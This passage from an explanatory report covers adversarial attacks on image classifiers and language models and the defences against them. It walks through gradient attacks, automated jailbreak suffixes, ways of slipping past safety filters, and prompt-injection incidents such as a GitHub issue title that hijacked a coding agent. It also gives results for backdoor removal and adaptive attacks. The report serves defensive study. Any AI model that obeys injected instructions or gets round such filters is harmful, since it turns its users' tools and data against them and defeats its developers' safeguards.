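For those, developers still depend on more training, which often leaves backdoors in place. In a newer version, targeted latent adversarial training, developers alter the model's internal activity to push it towards bad behaviour, then train it to behave well anyway, without needing to know the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this made backdoor removal more effective in the models tested, but it has no guarantee like the one for the faulty adding program.

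## How adversarial inputs make a model fail

Even a model trained only on clean data will fail on some inputs designed to fool it. Ordinary training leaves weaknesses that an attacker can exploit without first planting a backdoor. Researchers worked out much of the theory on image classifiers, where the mathematics is simplest.

### How invisible changes add up

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. A simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and a score above zero means "cat". An attacker who wants a lower score reduces each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and increases each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Every change moves the score in the same direction, so the total effect is:

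0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1

A cat picture that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, so the classifier gets it wrong. If black is 0 and white is 1, each change is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is too small to notice. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.03, because most of them would cancel out. A classifier that copes well with random noise can therefore still fail against an attacker.

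*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that if a model has n inputs, its weights have an average magnitude of m, and an attacker can change each input by at most ε, the attacker can move the score by up to ε × m × n. The attacker's influence therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when the limit on each change stays the same.

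### Following the gradient

A neural network has many layers, so the attacker can't simply read off one weight for each input. They can instead calculate the gradient, which shows how quickly the model's error would rise or fall if each input increased slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in the fast gradient sign method:

altered image = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights and J is the loss, or error. ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel value changes by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on fixed data, the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss.

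Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, to make an image classifier called GoogLeNet mislabel a photograph. On a simpler model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. The larger changes are visible, but people can still read the digits.

The perturbation budget is the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. Here it allows each number in the input to change by up to ε. Another common budget limits the total distance between the original and altered images, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Both budgets only roughly match what a person would notice. Moving a picture one pixel to the left can change many of its numbers by far more than ε, though hardly anyone would see the difference. A model that resists every attack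 within a budget may still fail against attacks outside it.

The fast method takes one large step and assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The error rate stayed between about 63 and 69 percent while ε ranged from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Making ε 16 times as large helped the attacker very little, probably because the gradient at the original image didn't reliably predict what happened further away.

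Projected gradient descent avoids this problem by taking many smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The loss is now L, xₜ is the image after t steps, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which reduces any change larger than the budget to the budget. With a budget of 0.01 and a step size of 0.004, for example, three upward steps would raise an input by 0.012, so the projection reduces the change to 0.01.

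Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the model's loss on them was very similar. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would do much better, which makes the method a useful test of a defence. They could not rule out that the searches had missed a few much more damaging images.

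### Why these inputs exist

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these failures to linearity. Engineers build neural networks from parts that behave almost like the simple classifier above, because such networks are easier to train. Small changes to an input can therefore add up in much the same way.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation on networks made of many linear pieces. If the explanation were strictly true, an image and its altered version should lie on the same piece. The two lay on different pieces, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This rules out the strict version, but small changes could still add up across several pieces if most of the pieces slope the same way.

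Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers use real patterns that people don't notice. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that helps it predict the label, whether that is a cat's ears or a faint texture that happens to be common in cat photographs. The researchers define a feature f as useful if it tends to agree with the correct label y, which is either +1 or −1:

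average of y × f(x) > 0

A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst change δ allowed by the budget:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) > 0

A faint texture may be useful but not robust, because a tiny change can erase it or replace it with the texture of another category. To find out whether such features really help with normal images, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

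1. They took an image, such as a cat, and chose a category for it, such as "dog".
2. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "dog".
3. They put the altered image, which still looked like a cat, into a new training set with the label "dog".
4. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

To a person, almost every image in the new training set looks mislabelled. But the table shows that the new classifier did far better than chance on the normal images. Chance is 10 percent here, because CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten categories.

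| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each category always changed to the same other one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. With random categories, the new classifier could have learned from faint traces of visible features, such as the outline of a dog, that the alterations might have added. When every cat becomes a "dog", the classifier learns from the visible features that dogs look like cats, which should make it do worse on normal images, so it must have learned something useful from the tiny alterations.

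Later researchers have questioned what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their usefulness, reasoning that if they are as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks instead exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights.

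Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes, so there is probably no single explanation. The cause matters for defence because a developer might lose nothing by fixing a blind spot, but stopping a classifier from using a faint yet predictive texture may make it less accurate on normal images.

### Attacks that transfer to other models and to physical objects

An image altered to fool one classifier often fools others, even those trained on different data. An attacker who can only send queries to a model can therefore design the attack on a similar model whose weights they have.

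Shared features would explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since two models that learn from similar photographs are likely to pick up the same faint textures. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five kinds of network on mislabelled images made with one original classifier. The original classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds of network that learned most from these images. Adversarial examples that exploit a flaw specific to one model's weights should transfer less well.

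Physical attacks are harder because the attacker can't edit the numbers that reach the classifier. A camera may record a stop sign from any distance or angle, in sunlight or rain, and may not pick up very small changes. The attacker therefore looks for an alteration that works on average across many simulated views, and usually has to make it larger. The result may be a visible sticker that drivers ignore as graffiti. The attacker can also only use colours a printer can produce and places where a sticker will stay on.

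### Searching over words

Someone attacking a language model can't adjust a word by 1 percent, the way they could make a pixel in an image 1 percent brighter. They have to replace whole tokens, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.

Most early jailbreaks were therefore the work of people who invented scenarios to talk a model out of refusing. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search. They left the harmful request as it was and looked for a string of extra tokens, called a suffix, that would make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A model that starts by agreeing will often continue with the rest of the answer. The loss they tried to reduce was:

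loss = −log P(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, so the attacker can calculate a gradient. The gradient only roughly indicates which token replacements in the suffix might help, so the attacker tests a selection of them, keeps the best and repeats the process. The resulting suffix may look like nonsense to a person.

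Zou and colleagues searched for one suffix that worked on many requests and on several small open-weight models at once. The suffix they found also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights they didn't have. They reported success rates of up to 84 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1 percent on Claude. One of the small models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why the suffix transferred so well to OpenAI's models. These 2023 results don't show how well such suffixes work on current models, but they do show that keeping the weights secret is not enough to prevent an automated attack.

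### How jailbreaks differ from prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, a web page or a document, and the model follows them while carrying out a task for the user, who is usually the victim.

An injected instruction can be something the model would normally be right to do. Forwarding an email is an ordinary task for an assistant, and only the source of the request makes it an attack. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little to prevent such attacks, because the model also has to identify where a request came from.

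A language model can't reliably tell its real instructions from text in the documents it reads, because both reach it as one sequence of tokens. Any priority it gives to its real instructions is learned behavior, and an attacker can look for wording that makes that behavior fail.

This is why David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that developers can fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. He suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, someone tricks a program into using its permissions to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. For example, a stranger who can't read a company's files may be able to email an AI assistant that can read them.

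Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. David C thinks this won't fully work for a language model, because the model may misidentify where an instruction came from. Blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" doesn't solve the problem either, since an attacker can rephrase them endlessly. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who hijacks the model can use every tool it has.

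Google's security staff are not hopeful about a complete fix either. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### Attacks on deployed agents in 2026

Prompt injection is now common on the public web, though most of it is crude. In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched Common Crawl, which archives 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Many of the initial matches were articles about the subject. Google used its Gemini model to sort the matches and had people check what was left.

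Most of the real attempts were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, promotion for a business, or efforts to keep AI agents away, one of which sent them to a page that never finished loading. A small number tried to steal data, and some tried to make an agent delete all the files on its user's computer, though Google thought the example it examined was unlikely to work. Malicious attempts rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. The search didn't cover most social media, and it could miss attacks with unusual wording. It counted planted instructions whether or not any agent had followed them.

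Other researchers have found attempts with a clearer financial motive. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, observed hidden text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer, the first such case it had seen. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that by August, criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection.

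The case with the clearest consequences involved Cline, an AI coding tool. In December 2025, its developers set up an agent based on Claude to sort the problem reports users post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The agent could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could post a report. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), an attacker could get the agent to run malicious code by hiding instructions in a report's title. The agent had limited permissions, but it shared temporary storage with the system that published new versions of Cline. An attacker who planted files there could reach the credentials for publishing software under Cline's name.

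Security researcher Adnan Khan warned Cline about the flaw on January 1. Cline acted only after he made it public on February 9, and then deleted the wrong credential. On February 17, someone used the credential that still worked to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

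OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken users' data. An attacker with the same access could have published something much worse. It's not certain that the intruder used prompt injection. Cline described how the attack could work but published no injected text, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" used this method. Either way, the agent's permissions were a serious mistake. Cline concluded that it had in effect let every GitHub user run commands on its system, and it removed the agent.

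Injected instructions can also come from a company the user has good reason to trust. In early December 2026, a developer in China found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning unusual error messages to his AI agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that the messages contained requests for the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own instructions and tools. The developer's tests suggested the messages came from Alibaba Cloud's servers rather than from a hacked copy of the tool.

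Alibaba Cloud said that it had sent the prompts to detect automated abuse and would stop returning them. It attributed the message to a high rate of requests, but the developer could get the same message with a single request. Another user could not reproduce it. There is no evidence that any agent sent the information, and the company has not said whether it received any. An agent that trusted every message from an official service would have had little reason to refuse.

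Some attacks on agents also exploit ordinary software flaws. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works in a web browser. Another browser extension could fake a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks, including reading the user's Gmail. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, the task ran silently. Manifold demonstrated the flaw but didn't report criminals using it. Unlike prompt injection, this flaw has a straightforward fix, which is to check whether a click came from a real user.

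## Defences against adversarial inputs

Some defences make the model harder to fool, while others catch attacks before they reach the user or limit what a fooled model can do. Nearly all of them work well against known attacks, but it is much harder to find out how well they work against an attacker who has studied them.

### Training the model on attacks

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the model's average loss L as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for the weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the perturbation budget allows:

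minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input and y is its correct label. Mądry and colleagues set out this objective in 2017 and used projected gradient descent to search for the worst δ. They attacked a batch of training images, adjusted the weights to reduce the errors on the altered images, then attacked the next batch using the new weights.

In the simple cat classifier, an attacker who can change each input by 0.01 can move the score by 1, because the changes add up across 1,000 small weights. If a single input with a weight of 1 identified cats nearly as well, the same attacker could move the score of a classifier using just that input by only 0.01. Ordinary training might still produce the 1,000 small weights because they are slightly more accurate on normal pictures, whereas adversarial training would produce the single large one.

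Adversarial training has to find each attack before the model can learn from it. If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. The model also loses some accuracy on normal images, because it has to stop using predictive patterns that an attacker can easily erase.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks. In a copy of its table from about 2024 on Nicholas Carlini's website, the top model correctly classified 93.27 percent of normal images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures. Its accuracy fell to 71.07 percent when the attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 of its 256 levels. An undefended classifier would score close to zero under the same attacks, so adversarial training clearly helps, but the top model still misclassified more than a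 quarter of the images under attack. It also needed 50 million artificial images for training, in addition to the dataset's own 50,000. Newer models may do better.

Adversarial training is harder for language models because attacks against them can take many queries to find. One common method uses 256,000 queries, in 500 steps of 512, to find a single 20-token suffix. Developers therefore often train on a collection of attacks that they prepared in advance, which does not train the model against new ones.

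### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that adversarial training can't. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every number in each copy, and has the classifier label them all. The most common label wins. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no attack can change the winner if it moves the image by less than a distance R:

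R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the winning label's share of the votes, and pB is the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the vote is 0.9 to 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof works because the noisy copies of the original image overlap with those of the altered one. Moving the image by a distance d can lower the winner's share by at most d/σ standard deviations and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. In the example, a move of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations. In the worst case, that lowers the winner's share from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises the runner-up's from 0.1 to 0.5, so any smaller move leaves the winner ahead.

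The user can only estimate the shares from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Getting a large radius also takes a lot of computing. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the user can be 99.9 percent confident only that the true share is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises to 1.6, but the classifier has to run 10,000 times for one picture.

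Cohen and colleagues built a classifier for ImageNet photographs that was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 49 percent of images. The radius is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the numbers that represent the image. A typical classifier receives an ImageNet photograph as about 150,000 numbers, so an attacker who spreads a distance of 0.5 evenly can change each by only about a third of a brightness level. More noise would give a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise and the vote closer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes and several results on the limits of smoothing.

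The guarantee doesn't carry over to the meaning of text. A picture with slightly different pixels still shows the same thing, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing every word. A developer could randomly delete words instead of adding noise and prove that changing three words never alters a filter's verdict, but someone writing a jailbreak can rewrite the whole message. A chatbot's answer is also free text, so there is no short list of labels to vote on.

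### Filters around the model

A company that runs a chatbot can use other models to monitor conversations and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic described such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The system's "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples for two filters. One filter checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples.

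*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original filters increased computation by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic. Attackers could also evade the filters by scattering a harmful question through a long, innocent-looking text, or by getting the model to answer in code words that a filter couldn't interpret without the question.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the question. This was harder to fool but took 50 percent more computation. To reduce that, they added a probe of the model's internal activity, which needs almost no extra computation because it uses numbers the model has already calculated. The probe checks every exchange and passes the most suspicious 5.5 percent to a larger, separate filter, and the final decision combines both scores. The two tend to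 make different mistakes, so the combination works better than either alone.

Anthropic tested each version by paying people to look for jailbreaks that would get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack is a serious flaw if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's.

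| System | Computing cost (earlier filters = 100) | Serious flaws found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in computing cost. If the original filters added 23 percent to the computing bill, the newest version would add less than 1 percent. The rate of false refusals fell from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the new design accounts for only a small part of that fall, because Anthropic's newer build of the old design had a rate of just 0.073 percent.

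The evidence on security is weaker than it looks in the table. If the newest version had the same flaw rate as the earlier filters, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Testers in the paid programme found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, but outside experts using automated tools found such jailbreaks for the version with both a small filter and a larger one. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute introduced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks (ones that work on most questions in a subject) in the best-defended systems.

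Filters that cover more subjects can interrupt more honest users. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, in which case an older model answered instead. Anthropic had set the filters to be cautious and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

A filter can also miss harm that isn't visible in any one exchange. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes 74 hours of testing by the firm Trajectory Labs. The testers never got Fable 5.1 alone to produce a complete working attack on a known software flaw, but in four sessions they got one by asking it for pieces that its rules allowed and having a weaker model supply the dangerous parts. A stricter filter could block some of those pieces, but it would also block programmers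 who need them for ordinary work.

### Limits on what an agent may do

Another approach is to assume that hidden instructions will sometimes fool the model and to keep the model from acting on them. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, does this by separating the user's instructions from the data that the agent reads:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out.
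2. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, and extracts the information that the program needs. It has no tools, so it can't act on any instructions it finds.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks whether the owner's rules allow that action with data from that source.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice. The plan is to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A hidden instruction in the invoice to forward the user's emails has no effect, because the plan contains no such step and the model that reads the invoice can't add one. A hidden instruction might still cause that model to extract a thief's account number. The interpreter records that the number came from an outside document, so a rule can require the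 user's approval before the agent pays an unfamiliar account.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox that only controls which services an agent can reach. If the sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can still send out private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow emails but block one that contains confidential data from a particular file.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was far more secure than several simpler defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, with a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness. The loss is greatest when the agent can't plan its work in advance. If a user writes "do whatever my manager's email asks", the planning model can't determine the steps without reading the email. The agent then has to refuse, ask for help or let the email influence the plan, which again exposes the agent to attack.

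Restricting the plan also doesn't stop a dishonest web page from leading the agent to write a false summary. Users who receive too many requests for approval may stop reading them. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python, and Python's flexibility makes it difficult to prove exactly where data can flow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* therefore recommends a simpler language built for security. Systems with several agents need further work because one agent can pick up a malicious instruction from a database and another can pass it on.

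### Attacks designed for the defence

A defence can look strong only because nobody has tried hard enough to break it. Some early defences for image classifiers interfered with the gradient that attackers follow, for example by rounding the input so that small changes had no effect until they crossed a threshold. Standard attacks then failed, although adversarial inputs still existed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could find these inputs, for example by replacing the unusable gradient with an approximation. Researchers have since expected anyone who proposes a defence to attack it with full knowledge of how it works.

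In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that developers of language-model defences usually tested them against a fixed list of old attacks, or used an automated search that they hadn't adapted to the defence. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then attacked 12 published defences. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

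Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated attack. One followed gradients, one trained a language model by trial and error to write better attacks, and one repeatedly varied the most promising attempts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
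| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Uses a separate detector | Protect AI | Over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Over 90% |
| | Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check that the attacker can't see | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
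| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

In the fixed tests, by contrast, old attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign. The figures are not a ranking of the defences, because the researchers tested the defences on different tasks.

On a selected set of tasks and defences, the human participants together broke every case, while the automated search broke 69 percent. A defence that withstands an automated search may therefore still fail against human attackers.

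The detectors failed partly because some successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many legitimate instructions. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

These results justify distrust of any low failure rate measured only against a list of known attacks. They don't settle how well every defence works. The researchers did not test CaMeL or Anthropic's classifiers, and they gave the automated attacks generous amounts of computing power and feedback that a real attacker might not have. For example, the search could use each detector's confidence score.

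### Results for models released in 2026

Anthropic's September system card contains both kinds of test. One uses a fixed benchmark of 1,804 prompt injections that the security firm Gray Swan selected from public competitions. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0 percent of the time against Fable 5.1. The rate was 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, and between 24 and 53 percent for most of the others.

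Anthropic also reports a test with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios. Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario. The table shows how many scenarios it succeeded in at least once, with and without the probes Anthropic uses to detect injected instructions.

| Model | Fixed benchmark, 15 tries | Coding scenarios broken, no probes | Coding scenarios broken, with probes |
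|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best of the three on the fixed benchmark but worse than Opus 5 against Shade. Sonnet 5, another Claude model, did far better than all three, with seven scenarios broken without probes and five with probes. Choosing a model for a coding agent by its benchmark score could therefore mean choosing the wrong one.

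Shade had some unrealistic advantages, since a real attacker seldom knows the exact task in advance or gets 200 tries unnoticed. But Gray Swan had trained Shade against earlier Claude models and did not adapt it to the new ones, so an attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 and its probes might do better than Shade.

A fixed benchmark also becomes less informative as its attacks age. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 after 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, the figure was 4.8 percent. Anthropic had added 670 newer attacks and nine scenarios to its report and changed some test conditions. Opus 5 also had a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, which is impressive but doesn't rule out that untested attacks would succeed.

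Attacks also succeed more often when attackers can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 percent for one very strong attack, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100. If every try had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the success rate for 100 would be above 99 percent. Some tasks are evidently much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who can choose among many targets has an advantage that the average success rate doesn't show.

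Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had reported this under a reassuring headline. Other companies have published less for outsiders to assess. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5 against known injection attacks, while Google published no such test for its Gemini 3 models.

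Jailbreaks have become harder to find, though mainly in the subjects that developers worry about most. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, said that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher from the institute said that some developers' models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Some less protected kinds of request took about ten minutes.

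*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. In one of the tests that Anthropic commissioned, Gray Swan's attacker got useful answers from Fable 5.1 to only two of 200 harmful or borderline questions. The two companies' models faced different questions and definitions of success, so these results can't show which model is safer.

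### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Developers can reply that an imperfect defence can still be worthwhile. Someone who could once break a model in ten minutes may give up if it takes several hours. More attempts also give the company more chances to notice the attack, ban the account and fix the weakness. Nasr and colleagues don't refute this argument, because they tested whether attackers could break each defence and did not measure the effort required.

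A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two methods of disguising questions and answers. Its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one method and 32.3 percent with the other. The disguise may therefore make the answer useless to an attacker who needs accurate instructions for a complicated task. But the large difference between the two methods suggests that a patient attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less.

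Increasing the effort an attack takes is a weaker defence when many people can reuse one attacker's work. A universal jailbreak might take an expert 30 hours to find, but others could then copy it from a website in 30 seconds. Anthropic takes this into account by rating a jailbreak on how easily people can find and use it, as well as on how much it helps them and how many tasks it works for. Automated attacks also reduce the effort needed to find a jailbreak in the first place.

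Prompt injection is especially easy to repeat. An attacker can send the same email to a million people whose assistants summarise their inboxes. Even if it works 0.1 percent of the time, it will hijack 1,000 assistants. The sender doesn't need an account with the AI company, so the company may have none to ban. The first victim may also lose money before anyone has seen the attack.

Making attacks harder is most useful for a chatbot whose operator can monitor customers and correct mistakes. It is much less reassuring for an agent that reads strangers' messages and can take irreversible actions. For that agent, limits on its permissions matter more than a small improvement in its benchmark score. An assistant that needs approval for every payment to a new account can still be fooled by a malicious email, but that email alone can't empty the user's bank account.

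## Where theft and model-specific attacks meet

Limiting what an agent may do is an ordinary security measure, even though it guards against a flaw in the model. Attackers can also combine theft with model-specific attacks. They can use stolen weights to write better jailbreaks, and they may be able to get closer to the weights by fooling a model.

### What a thief can do with stolen weights

A thief who runs a stolen model on their own computers can leave out the developer's filters, which are separate programs. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is in the weights, but the developer put it there through fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning can remove it. Rescorla reports that this is fairly easy with current open-weight models and makes them only slightly less capable. Uncensored versions of popular open-weight models are already widely available, and a thief could modify a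 stolen closed model the same way.

The theft also puts the company's own service at greater risk because it gives a black-box attacker white-box access. The thief can calculate gradients and test millions of inputs without being noticed or banned. The jailbreak suffixes that Zou and colleagues developed on other models rarely worked on Claude, but a thief with Claude's weights could develop new ones on Claude itself.

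A jailbreak that works on the stolen model might still fail on the live service, because the service's filters might block it. The filters offer less protection if the thief copied them too. A company that discovers a theft should consider replacing its filters, which is much quicker than training a new model.

### From a malicious prompt to the weights

MathGPT was an application that used GPT-3 to turn maths questions into Python code, then ran the code to answer them. RAND describes an attacker who wrote prompts that made GPT-3 produce different code. This gave the attacker access to the application's environment variables, settings where programmers often keep passwords and keys. The attacker could also make the application run code that never finished. Nvidia's security testers found a similar flaw in LangChain, a common toolkit for building applications with language models.

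GPT-3's weights were on OpenAI's computers, so the attack on MathGPT could not have reached them. A developer that runs model-written code close to its own weights puts them at greater risk, which is why RAND lists prompts that trigger code execution among the ways to steal weights. RAND also points out that a company may use a model for security, for example to spot malicious network traffic. An intruder who fools that model gets past one of the defences around the weights.

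RAND's security levels for weights therefore include some measures that protect the model itself:

| Level | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Input reconstruction | The company puts secret text before each user's prompt, to reduce the user's control over the answer |
| SL2 | Adversarial training | The company adds examples of known attacks to the training data |
| SL3 | Adversarial input detection | A separate program looks for hostile inputs and blocks them |
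| SL3 | Query limits | The company caps how quickly one account can use the model, to slow copying |
| SL4 | Adversarial output detection | A separate program blocks answers that seem to result from an attack |
| SL4 | Output reconstruction | The company makes small random changes to the outputs, so that they reveal less about the weights |

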